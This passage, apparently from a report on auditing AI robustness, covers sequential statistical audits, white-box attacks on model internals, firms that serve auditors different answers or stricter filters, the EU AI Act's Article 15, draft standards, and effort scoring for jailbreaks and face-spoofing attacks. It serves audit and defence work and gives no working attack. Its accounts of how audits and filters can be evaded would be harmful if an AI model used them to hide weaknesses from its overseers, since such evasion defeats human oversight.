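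0.15 × 2 + 0.85 × (0.70 ÷ 0.85) = 0.30 + 0.70 = 1

so the game is fair. If accuracy is higher, the auditor loses money on average. In a fair or losing game, a player has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever turning one unit into 20, whatever they bet on and whenever they stop. An auditor who reaches 20 can therefore reject the model's hypothesis with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. Two right answers and five wrong ones are enough, because 2⁵ × (0.70 ÷ 0.85)² is about 21.7. In more refined versions, the auditor adjusts the predicted accuracy as results come in, and spreads the money over several possible starting points in case the search needs time to find a weak subgroup.

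Testing the auditor's hypothesis takes longer. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid method can usefully test it before the budget runs out, because a search that has found nothing so far might still succeed on its next test. The auditor then starts a second series of bets that the model does well on the subgroups the search has selected. If the winnings from this second series reach 20, the model passes.

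A pass means that the search found no failing subgroup. It shows that none exists only if the search would have found one. Zhou and colleagues prove this for a search that is guaranteed to reach failing subgroups, if any exist, as its budget grows without limit. Some methods have this property, including random sampling combined with a program that learns where errors occur, but the property does not establish how many tests are enough. Developers of broken classifier defences similarly assumed that their searches would have found any failures. Zhou and colleagues warn against claiming overall robustness when the auditor is weak.

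One set of experiments shows how easily a weak search can pass a faulty model. The experiments used 448 graduate-level science questions and simulated a model's answers, so its true accuracy was known. The required accuracy was 85%, but the model got only 25–40% of chemistry questions right in the worst case and 60–77% in the mildest faulty case. The minimum subgroup size was 5% of inputs, and each audit could use up to 250 questions. Auditors who knew where the weakness lay could expose it in as few as 15 to 25 questions. Among auditors who didn't know, those who adapted their questions did much better than those who followed a fixed plan, who often passed the faulty model. When the model wasn't faulty, every method usually passed it, but adaptive auditors needed more questions because they concentrated better on its weaker areas.

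A second experiment used real errors, made by a language model that had extracted information about patients' lives, such as whether they had stable housing, from 81 clinical notes. The model agreed with human experts in 88% of 2,268 comparisons, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories and fell below the required 83% in 11 of them. An auditor who knew only the average would have missed these failures. The auditing program was not given the accuracy of any category, but it learned to sample the weak ones more often (the rank correlation between accuracy and sampling frequency was −0.84). The best adaptive method again detected failures more often than fixed plans did.

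These results suggest that an auditor can check a search before relying on it by planting weaknesses in copies of the model and counting how many the search finds. If it misses most of them, a passed test is weak evidence that the model is robust. Even if it finds them all, it may miss an unfamiliar kind of weakness. Automated attacks on chatbots, for example, have missed jailbreaks that people found.

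The minimum subgroup size matters most for security. Suppose the minimum is 5% of all inputs, the required accuracy is 85%, and a model always fails on 0.75% of inputs but handles the rest perfectly. The failures make up at most 0.75 ÷ 5 = 15% of any subgroup large enough to count, so the model's accuracy there is at least 85%. The model's hypothesis is then true, even though an attacker could cause an error at will. Adversarial inputs are usually far rarer than 0.75% of ordinary traffic, and attackers look for such rare failures. An auditor can lower the minimum, but finding smaller subgroups takes a larger budget. If the auditor has no real inputs and generates test cases instead, the percentages refer to the generated cases, which may differ from what users send.

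### What better access adds

An auditor with more access to the system can run a stronger search. The table, based mainly on the survey by Casper and colleagues, shows what each level of access adds.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Effect on a passed test |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Run test sets, write attacks by hand, search without gradients, and try attacks prepared on other models | The result covers attackers who can do no more than this |
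| Weights and internal computations | Follow gradients, attack internal signals, retrain the model, and study parts of the system separately | Failed attacks carry more weight, because the search was stronger |
| Documents, code, data and the developer's own tests | Look for shortcuts in development and design tests for the gaps | The auditor has better reasons to think the tests covered likely weaknesses |

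Access to a model's weights helps an auditor even if attackers will never have them. Casper and colleagues report that researchers used models with public weights to develop several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were secret. An auditor with the real weights can design attacks on the model itself instead of relying on attacks to transfer from another model. They can also retrain the model on a few harmful examples to see whether safety training only hid some of its abilities.

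Attacks on internal signals are especially useful for language models. An auditor can make tiny changes to the numbers that the model computes from words, though not to the words themselves, and can use the gradient to search for changes that cause harmful behaviour. If the model resists these changes, the auditor has stronger evidence of robustness than failed text attacks provide, because the search covered more possibilities. A successful attack is harder to interpret because there may be no text that produces the altered numbers. It reveals a possible weakness but does not refute a claim about what users can make the model do.

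White-box access can also give direct evidence that a model will not behave in some way. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot can compare its replies to conservative and liberal users. An auditor with access to its internal signals can train a program to predict the user's politics from them. If the program fails, the chatbot probably does not adapt its answers to the user's politics. This is not proof, since a better program might succeed, and researchers have fully explained only how networks perform simple tasks.

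Some auditors think the case against black-box audits goes too far. In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), the blogger mathbabe, whose company carries out such audits, calls a paper critical of them a "weird result" of academics writing about work that mostly happens outside academia. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that a black-box audit does not depend on how a model works inside, and that its results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. Both defences are more persuasive when an auditor wants to measure an average, such as the share of loan applicants a model approves in each group. A claim about the worst case depends much more on how strong the auditor's search for failures was.

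Developers also worry that auditors could leak model weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their own analyses through an interface that does not let them copy the model, or work in a secure room at the company. They compare this to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.

### When a firm gives the auditor special answers

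A black-box test shows how a system behaves in practice only if the firm gives the auditor the same answers it gives everyone else. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies firms that give the auditor different answers during fairness audits, in which a regulator checks whether a model gives favourable decisions equally often to different groups.

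Suppose a regulator sends a lender 100 applications from men and 100 from women, and the lender's model approves 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The lender changes 20 of the women's refusals to approvals before replying, but keeps using the original model for its customers. The regulator sees equal approval rates. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues write that regulators currently have to tell firms about an audit in advance, which makes this deception easier. They also cite differences in how Facebook's recommendation algorithm behaved before and during a study by outside scientists, although such differences do not by themselves prove an intention to deceive.

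An auditor can try to catch such a firm by checking its answers against independent knowledge. In the lending example, the regulator might know which applicants later repaid loans elsewhere, and become suspicious if the lender's decisions fit these facts too poorly. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that this cannot work if the firm knows what the auditor will compare its answers with. The firm can then work out which sets of answers would look both fair and plausible to the auditor. The audit makes sense only if at least one such set exists, so the firm can always choose one.

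If the auditor keeps the comparison data secret, the chance of detection depends on two distances. The first, δ, is how far the auditor's data are from the nearest set of answers that would count as fair. The second, τ, is how far a firm's answers may differ from the auditor's data before the auditor calls them suspicious. The auditor catches every manipulation of the kind studied if δ equals τ, and none if δ is zero, because the firm can then reach a fair set of answers without moving away from the auditor's data. The published formula for values in between has a sign error and can give probabilities above 1. With the sign corrected and δ at one-tenth of τ, the chance of detection is about 20% with 100 test questions and 98% with 1,000. The theorem behind these results assumes that the firm's honest model is equally likely to be anywhere within τ of the auditor's data, which may not hold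 for real models.

In experiments with census records and photographs of celebrities, firms could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When the researchers increased the number of test questions from 100 to 5,000, the gap a firm could hide shrank to zero in one of four settings, where the model had to tell whether a person was smiling. Honest models make few errors on this task, so the auditor could set a strict tolerance. In the other three settings, firms could still hide some unfairness.

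The result about public knowledge also applies to robustness audits. A developer who knows the test prompts can block those and leave the model vulnerable to other prompts. A developer who can recognise the auditor's account can also send its queries through stricter filters than other users get. The developer does not have to calculate plausible false answers, because the auditor hopes to see refusals or correct labels.

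In a fairness audit, a firm's altered answers can differ from the facts, and the auditor's private data may reveal this. This method of detection does not work in a robustness test, because the altered answers are the correct ones and so match the auditor's data. The situation resembles the case in which δ is zero and the auditor has no chance of catching the firm.

Auditors of robustness need ways to tell whether they are testing the same model that customers use. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the firm receives all the questions at once and can tell that they come from the auditor. An auditor can make the questions harder to identify by sending some of them individually, without notice, from ordinary accounts. It can then compare the replies with those given to its official account. The comparison is imperfect because thousands of attempted jailbreaks do not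 look like ordinary use. An auditor with the weights can run the model directly, but still has to check that the developer uses the same weights and filters for its customers. Cryptographic methods can help prove that a firm's answers during an audit are faithful, but Garcia Bourrée and colleagues describe them as intrusive, technically restrictive and not yet adopted.

### Why findings expire

Even an honest firm can change its model the day after an audit. Owotogbe and colleagues list three changes that can make evidence of robustness outdated: changes in the data a system receives, in the deployed model, and in the conditions of use. For security, new attacks matter as well. Each of these affects different parts of the evidence:

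| What changes | Clean result on random inputs | Failed attacks | Robustness certificate | Successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Needs a new test | Need a new test | Needs a new calculation | May no longer work |
| The filters around the model | Needs a new test if it covered the whole system | Need a new test if they covered the whole system | Still holds for the model alone | May no longer work |
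| The inputs users send | No longer describes current use | Still describe the tested inputs | Still holds around the tested inputs | Still works on the tested inputs |
| The attacks people know about | Still holds for inputs drawn the same way | Become weaker evidence | Still holds within its region | Still works |

When a model's weights change, earlier test results no longer apply to the product. The auditor cannot assume that a small update has a small effect, because the number of certificates varied so much between almost identical networks. Changing the filters can matter as much as changing the model, because the filters may provide most of the system's resistance.

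The discovery of a new attack leaves the audited system unchanged, so the old report remains accurate about which attacks failed. However, the report now gives less reason to believe that other attacks would fail too. If the new attack works within the threat model, a claim that no such attack exists was already false on the day of the audit.

A finding that a model is vulnerable can also go out of date if the developer repairs the weakness. The successful attack still refutes the claim about the old version, but the auditor has to repeat the attack on the new version to judge it. If the attack now fails, the auditor should try variations before accepting the repair, because a filter that recognises the original wording may miss a paraphrase.

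## What the law asks auditors to check

An auditor who checks a product against a law takes the criteria from the law rather than from the developer's own claim. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, explicitly covers adversarial inputs. Its main technical duties apply to high-risk systems and fall mainly on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, such as part of a medical device, or if it poses a significant risk in one of eight listed areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk.

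### The wording of Article 15

Article 15 contains the requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The table summarises the official text from the European Commission's *Article 15* page.

| Paragraph | Duty | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle | Which level is appropriate, and how much variation is consistent |
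| 2 | The Commission must encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness | When they will exist, and whether they will cover cybersecurity |
| 3 | The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use | Which measure of accuracy to use |
| 4 | The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies | How much effort this demands |
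| 5 | The system must be resilient to unauthorised third parties who exploit its vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance | How resilient, and to which attackers |

Paragraph 5 lists adversarial examples alongside poisoning, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". The provider's technical solutions must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks, but only "where appropriate". A provider can therefore argue that a particular measure does not suit its system, and an auditor has to judge that argument.

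Only the first of the five verbs is about stopping an attack from working. A provider whose classifier is easy to fool could rely partly on the other four kinds of measure, for example by blocking accounts that upload many suspicious images. An auditor should still ask for evidence that the detection works, since Carlini and Wagner got past all ten detectors they tested.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits someone who hides instructions in a document that an agent will read. It fits someone who writes a jailbreak less well, because they usually have permission to use the system. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) nevertheless places jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity, because they exploit a vulnerability to get round safety restrictions.

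### Robustness and cybersecurity as separate duties

The Act covers what engineers call adversarial robustness under cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues interpret the Act's "robustness" as resistance to accidental disturbances and its "cybersecurity" as resistance to deliberate ones. An auditor who read only the paragraph on robustness would miss the duty to address adversarial examples.

The 2019 expert guidelines on which the Act builds counted resistance to attack as part of technical robustness. The Commission's first draft moved it to cybersecurity, but one of the recitals (the explanatory statements before the articles) still uses "robustness" in the older sense.

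Nolte and colleagues find several problems with the split. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines cybersecurity to include accidental causes as well as deliberate ones, which is broader than its meaning in Article 15. Yet a provider can use a certificate under that law to show compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers those requirements. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, offers a similar route. The auditor has to check whether the certificate or declaration deals with adversarial examples.

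The wording of the two duties also differs, since a system must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attackers. Nolte and colleagues infer that the robustness duty, which covers accidents, is slightly stricter, and suggest that providers have more control over accidents than over attacks. The Act requires organisational measures, such as staff procedures, only in the paragraph on accidents. Other EU cybersecurity laws require them against attacks too, so it is unclear whether AI providers can leave them out.

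In practice, an auditor may not know which duty applies. If a vandal paints on a road sign and a car misreads it, the error is the same whether the vandal wanted to fool the car or only to decorate the sign. Only the first is an attempt to alter the system's outputs.

### Why Article 15 contains no pass mark

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) object that Article 15 sets goals without metrics or acceptable limits. Like Owotogbe and colleagues, they want the behaviour and the conditions specified, and they add that both depend on how people will use the system.

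Two studies of networks that detect disease in medical images show how much the word "robust" can cover. Researchers working on kidney cancer tested their classifier with six adversarial attacks, each at three strengths. Researchers working on tuberculosis trained theirs on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both groups measured how well the network separated positive from negative cases before and after the change, but the first studied the effect of attacks and the second the effect of a new population. The tuberculosis study therefore does not show that the X-ray system was safe from attack, or that its developers could leave attacks out of a legal assessment.

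Nolte and colleagues note that researchers often measure robustness by how far accuracy falls under disturbance, and that a model may look more robust with one measure of accuracy than with another. Suppose a system checks 1,000 identity documents, of which 50 are forged. Without an attack, it catches 45 forgeries and accepts 940 of the 950 genuine documents, so its accuracy is 98.5%. After the forgers alter their images, it catches only 5 forgeries but still accepts 940 genuine documents, so its accuracy is 94.5%. An auditor could truthfully report that accuracy fell by four percentage points, although the share of forgeries caught fell from 90% to 10%.

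"Consistent" performance is just as hard to define. Nolte and colleagues suggest that it could mean low variance over time, but how much variance is acceptable depends on the context. Le and Cao's experiments suggest that this could matter a great deal after retraining.

The Act covers whole systems, while most researchers test models. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring providers to assess each component separately and then combine the results. This approach can miss failures in how components interact, so an auditor should test the finished system too.

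Some practical guides reduce the requirements to whether the provider did any testing. *Article 15*, a page by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes/no check that the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes checks on whether the system has been subjected to extreme loads and whether someone monitors changes in its data. These checks can identify providers who did nothing, but they cannot distinguish a strong attack test from a weak one.

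Article 13 of the Act requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect. If the provider states this level precisely, including the attacks and conditions, the auditor has a claim to check.

### Who carries out the assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which the Act defines as the process of demonstrating whether the system meets the requirements. Under Article 43, who performs it depends on the type of system:

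| System | Assessor |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body, or a public authority for some uses such as law enforcement |
| Systems in the other seven listed areas, such as education and employment | The provider |
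| Regulated products and their safety components | Whoever the law on that product requires |

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can assess its own compliance with Article 15. It must check its quality management system and its technical documentation, but no outsider has to attack the software first.

Even regulated products do not always need an outside assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, clarifies that a manufacturer may still rely on harmonised standards instead of a notified body if the law on its product allows it.

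When a notified body does take part, Annex VII of the Act lets it ask the provider for further tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It can get access to the training and test data. It can also get the trained model and its parameters, but only on a reasoned request, after other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. An auditor who needs the parameters for white-box attacks could argue that black-box tests cannot settle a claim about attackers who have the weights.

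The supply of assessors is also a problem. Under certain conditions, the Omnibus lets bodies that already assess regulated products also assess the AI in them for 18 months from July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before Article 15 applies to those products. Bodies that want to continue will need a designation under the AI Act itself.

The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" to the system, but not after every change. The text reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Planned retraining may fall outside this definition, even though it can change how the model responds to attacks. An auditor should therefore check whether the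 original plan includes new attack tests after each round of retraining.

### Dates and fines

Providers do not yet have to comply with Article 15. The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems when it came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 in the eight listed areas and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products and their safety components. According to the amended law, the delay is partly due to late standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

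Systems on the market before these dates have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design does not change. An auditor may find two similar products on sale in 2029, only one of which has to meet Article 15.

Under the Omnibus, Article 15 also no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent rules into machinery law. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit specific AI Act duties where the product's own law protects people at least as well. The auditor of a robot or a medical device therefore has to read both the AI Act and the law for that product.

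Providers who breach their duties risk fines under Article 99 of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the limit is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, and the Omnibus extends this rule to somewhat larger "small mid-caps". A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would face a fine of at most €3 million. Giving misleading information to a notified body or an authority carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

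A successful attack can lead an authority to investigate the provider, though it does not by itself prove a breach of the law. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024) points to the Act's duty to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

### Draft prEN 18282 and other standards

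Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 15 lacks. Providers do not have to use them, but once the Official Journal of the EU has cited a standard, a provider who follows it gets a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers. The Commission asked the standards organisations for concrete specifications that others can verify, including testing procedures. According to Tamponi and colleagues, it also asked for at least a range of technical options where no single method suits every use.

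The standards were due by 30 April 2025. The one most relevant to adversarial examples, prEN 18282, was still a draft when the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC sent it out for enquiry in May 2026. As a draft, it gives no presumption of conformity and, according to its cover, may change without notice.

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the enquiry version, takes the provider through these steps:

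1. Describe the system, its surroundings and the parts that need protection.
2. Identify its AI-specific vulnerabilities and the threats to them.
3. Decide which of the resulting risks matter and which are acceptable.
4. Choose measures against each kind of attack. For adversarial attacks, the headings follow the five verbs of Article 15.
5. Test the system, and document the results.

The part on adversarial testing covers the choice of relevant attacks, the design and running of tests, and assumptions about what the attacker knows. Another part covers which events in a system's life should trigger testing. These topics correspond to weaknesses that have undermined many published tests, including weak attacks and an unstated threat model.

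The draft also has a clause on acceptance criteria, and according to its scope, it provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution is adequate. But the clause covers all kinds of high-risk systems and attacks in less than a page, so it is unlikely to include a table of numerical pass marks. The provider will more likely have to set a limit that suits the risk and defend it.

Two principles at the front of the draft give providers more flexibility. One lets them replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another measure, if they justify it in the technical documentation. The other acknowledges that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk, and the draft does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. Both principles are realistic, but they mean that auditors spend much of their time judging the provider's justifications instead of checking results.

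The draft defines an adversarial example as an input that differs slightly from a typical one. Many real attackers do not limit themselves to small changes, as Gilmer and colleagues showed. The draft's definition of model evasion is broader and doesn't mention the size of the change, and the draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection separately. A provider who tested only tiny changes to pixels would therefore have covered only some of the attacks the draft defines.

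The draft leaves ordinary computer security to other standards. To distinguish AI-specific vulnerabilities from ordinary ones, Nolte and colleagues propose imagining the same system with fixed, human-written rules in place of the AI model. A vulnerability is AI-specific if it would disappear with that change. The test works well for a stolen password, which a thief could use in either system. It works less well for spam filters, because spammers can get past fixed rules too.

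Other standards give more general guidance. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part describes statistical tests, mathematical proofs and practical trials, and its second covers the proofs in more detail. A third part, on adversarial attacks and changing data, was still in preparation in late 2025. ETSI EN 304 223, from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, sets baseline security requirements for AI systems over their whole life cycle.

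| Document | Testing | Pass level for resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-1 | Describes methods for assessing neural networks | None |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Explains how to use mathematical proofs | None that applies to all systems |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Expected to cover adversarial attacks and changing data | Not settled in late 2025 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Requires security testing before release | No general success rate |
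| Draft prEN 18282 | Covers adversarial testing, red teaming and events that trigger tests | Has acceptance criteria, probably set according to risk |

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that standards covering all sectors can ever be specific enough. They propose adding standards for particular fields and a shared collection of tests that experts update as methods improve. Such a collection would suit adversarial testing, where an attack that is strong when a committee starts writing a standard may be weak by the time the committee publishes it. But the collection would need clear version numbers, or two auditors could apply different tests under the same name.

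### The duty to attack general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks, and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. These duties have applied since August 2025, but Article 15 does not apply yet.

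Nolte and colleagues considered whether the "adequate" level in Article 55 is a lower standard than the "appropriate" level in Article 15. In English it could be, but the German, French, Spanish and Italian versions each use one word for both. More importantly, Article 55, unlike Article 15, contains no explicit duty to withstand accidental disturbances, though these affect language models too.

Article 55 requires providers to search for weaknesses but does not set a required result. Finding a universal jailbreak does not by itself break the law, but the provider must assess and reduce the risk. No system that the UK AI Security Institute had examined by late 2025 would have met a requirement of zero jailbreaks.

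A voluntary Code of Practice explains how providers can comply. Signatories write a safety and security framework that defines the levels of risk they will accept. They also commit to safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaking, and in many cases to independent external evaluation. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the code requires extensive measures against misuse, while the Act itself contains relatively little on the subject. The code is weak from an auditor's point of view because "robust enough" depends largely on limits that the signatory has chosen.

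General-purpose models don't need a notified body's approval before release. The Commission's AI Office supervises their providers and can request access to a model, then evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so. This lets a public authority repeat attacks instead of only reading about them.

### State laws in the US

Several American states have written legislation for developers of the most capable models. Under New York's RAISE Act, supervision focuses mainly on a safety plan that the developer writes, and the developer must report serious safety incidents. The act does not set a required level of resistance to jailbreaks. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028.

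As drafted in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and another bill, AB 1405, would have created a public register of AI auditors. A register can exclude auditors with a record of misconduct, but it does not specify which attacks the remaining auditors should run.

An auditor checking a developer's plan tests resistance to attack only if the plan or the law contains a commitment about it. If the developer commits to letting no more than 5% of a specified set of attacks succeed, the auditor can run those attacks and count the successes. If the developer instead commits to "regular red teaming", the auditor can confirm that the exercises took place and that someone acted on the findings, but the developer could pass even if a skilled attacker can break its model in ten minutes.

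### Does Article 15 demand the impossible?

Article 15 can seem to ask for something nobody can deliver:

1. High-risk systems must be resilient to attackers who exploit their vulnerabilities.
2. No known method makes a complex model withstand every attack.
3. Therefore no provider of such a model can comply.

The second premise is well supported, but the conclusion follows only if "resilient" means immune, and other parts of the Act suggest that it doesn't. Article 15 requires solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Nolte and colleagues explain that under Article 8, compliance must take account of the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and that Article 9 allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable. They conclude that the law does not require complex models to resist all adversarial attacks.

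This reading solves the logical problem, but it could let a provider excuse almost any failure as the state of the art if the best available defence still fails on a quarter of attacked images. The Act limits that excuse in two ways. A provider who ignored well-known attacks, or relied on a defence that researchers had already broken, would fall short of the state of the art. And even using the best available defence does not excuse an unacceptable remaining risk.

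Some systems may therefore be impossible to make compliant for a particular use. For example, a service might open bank accounts with no safeguard except a classifier that checks uploaded identity photographs. If forgers can regularly get past the best available classifier, better testing will not make the service acceptable. The provider could add a human check, require a live video or restrict what new accounts can do. If none of these lowers the risk enough, the provider cannot lawfully sell the system for that purpose, which is an ordinary result in product safety law.

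Most cases will be less clear, and two competent auditors could disagree about the same system. One might accept a 10% attack success rate because a person reviews every decision, while the other might reject it because the reviewers rarely overrule the model. To settle this, they would need evidence about the reviewers as well as the model, and a stated limit on acceptable harm. Article 15 requires providers to reach an appropriate level of robustness, but until standards or court decisions define that level more precisely, the provider has to propose the limit and the auditor has to decide whether it is justified.

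## What auditors can attest without proof of robustness

An auditor who cannot attest that a model resists every attack can still defend four kinds of narrower statement: the system resists attackers with stated skill, time and equipment; the developer tested it soundly; a successful attack can do only limited harm; and the operator detects attacks, fixes the weakness and tests again. Nobody can prove smart cards or face-recognition systems secure either, but their buyers have relied for years on statements about attackers' skill and equipment.

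### Testing face recognition with masks and screens

Someone trying to pass as another person can hold a printed photograph, a mask or a video up to the camera. Specialists call this a presentation attack, and the object an artefact. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers how to test for such attacks and report the results. A laboratory that tests only the spoof detector reports how often the detector misjudges artefacts and real people, while one that tests the full system reports how often an impostor gets through.

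The standard sets no pass level, so laboratories and industry bodies add their own. According to iBeta's *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters*, the laboratory grades its tests by the time, expertise and source material an attacker needs, and its first level allows eight hours per subject or type of artefact. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), from an industry association for secure login, contains these limits for systems that compare a selfie with the photograph in an identity document:

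| Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers accepted when they present their own face | Under 1% | Under 1 in 3,000 |
| Genuine users rejected | Under 7% | Under 7% if the user photographs the document, under 5% if the phone reads its chip |
| Impostors accepted, for each type of artefact | At most 7% | At most 7% |
| Impostors accepted, all types together | Under 4% | Under 4% |
| People in the matching test | 25 | 100 |
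| People in the spoofing test | 15 | 15 |

The test has four main steps:

1. The developer fixes the matching threshold and gives the laboratory a working copy. If the product is only software, the laboratory has sole control of the copy, and the developer never receives the test images.
2. The laboratory measures how often the system rejects genuine users and how often it confuses them with one another. For both figures, the upper end of an 80% confidence interval has to meet the limit.
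3. Testers present six types of simpler artefact and eight types of more demanding ones, and continue each attempt until the system decides.
4. The laboratory calculates the success rate for each type and for all of them together.

The fixed threshold prevents a developer from using a strict setting against impostors and a lenient one for genuine users. The overall spoofing limit is also needed, because a system can meet the limit for each type of artefact and still accept too many attempts in total. Suppose that testers make ten attempts with each of 14 types of artefact for each of 15 people, or 150 per type and 2,100 in all. A system may accept up to ten of the 150 attempts for any one type. If it accepted ten for every type, the total would be 140, or 6.7%, and it would fail the overall limit.

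An attacker still has a fair chance of spoofing a system that passes. The FIDO Alliance requires these systems to stop a user after five tries. If one type of artefact works 7% of the time and the tries are independent, an attacker who uses it five times has a 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%, chance of success. The spoofing limits also apply to the observed rate, with no allowance for sampling error. Ten successes in 150 independent attempts, an observed rate of 6.7%, are compatible with a true rate of about 11%.

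### Points for time, skill and equipment

Common Criteria is an international scheme under which laboratories evaluate the security of computer products. Its evaluators look for attacks that work and score how hard each one is. The general table in version 3.1 of the scheme's Common Evaluation Methodology has five factors, shown here with some of their scores:

| Factor | Lowest score | An intermediate score | Highest score |
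|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day: 0 | Up to a month: 4 | Over six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layperson: 0 | Expert: 6 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Sensitive: 7 | Critical: 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited: 0 | Moderately hard to get: 4 | Difficult to get: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 | Several kinds of custom-built equipment: 9 |

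Evaluators add up the scores for each attack. A product resists attackers of "basic" potential if every workable attack they find scores at least 10. The higher grades require at least 14, 20 and 25. An attack that takes an expert a month, with sensitive design information, moderately difficult access and specialised equipment, scores 4 + 6 + 7 + 4 + 4 = 25, so a product with no easier weakness would earn the top grade. The result depends on the evaluators' judgement and on how well they searched, but a buyer can learn from it which attackers the evaluators had in mind.

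ISO/IEC 19989-1, *Information security*, brings biometric products into this scheme. In draft requirements by the Biometric iTC, a group that works on Common Criteria for biometrics, spoof detection is "selection-based", meaning it applies only if the product's security specification includes a particular option. A certificate alone therefore does not show that anyone tested a biometric product against spoofs such as masks, so buyers need to read its scope.

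### Why language models are a worse fit

Effort ratings suit face recognition because the task is narrow and it is clear whether the system has accepted an impostor. An attacker has to obtain a victim's image, make an artefact and present it within a few tries. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues, 2021), a paper by German security officials, product testers and researchers, recommends choosing tasks with favourable conditions like these while the methods for auditing neural networks mature. The list of artefacts changes slowly, but laboratories still have to keep up with it. The FIDO Alliance, for example, added deepfake videos in 2023.

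Jailbreaks meet few of these conditions. Testers have to judge whether an answer is harmful, users can try thousands of prompts, and the techniques change every few months. Jailbreaks would also score low. The UK AI Security Institute's expert needed more than seven hours to find a universal jailbreak. If that work fitted into a day and required only public information, unlimited access and standard equipment, the attack would score 6 for expertise and 0 for every other factor, so the system would miss even the basic grade.

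The strongest objection to effort ratings is that the first attacker's effort is a poor guide to the second's. A thief needs a new mask for each person he impersonates, but anyone can paste a published jailbreak into a chatbot. Laboratories that evaluate smart cards already score the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it. Auditors of language models should do the same, and treat the score for finding an attack as valid only while the attack stays secret.

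An auditor can report, for example, that three experienced testers with ordinary access spent 200 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. This is useful if the report also gives the testers' record on similar models, since their failure is little evidence of robustness if they have never broken a similar model.

### A sound testing process

An auditor can also attest that the developer's tests deserve to be believed: that competent people attacked the system with methods suited to it, recorded every result and reported the unfavourable ones. To find out what such an audit should include, Owotogbe and colleagues reviewed 74 studies, selected from 2,890 records, and derived 43 requirements. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate them. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2% expressed agreement. Two comments led the researchers to add a 44th requirement, about components from outside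 suppliers. These are the requirements that bear most directly on attacks:

| Subject | What the audit should do | Practitioners who agreed |
|---|---|---|
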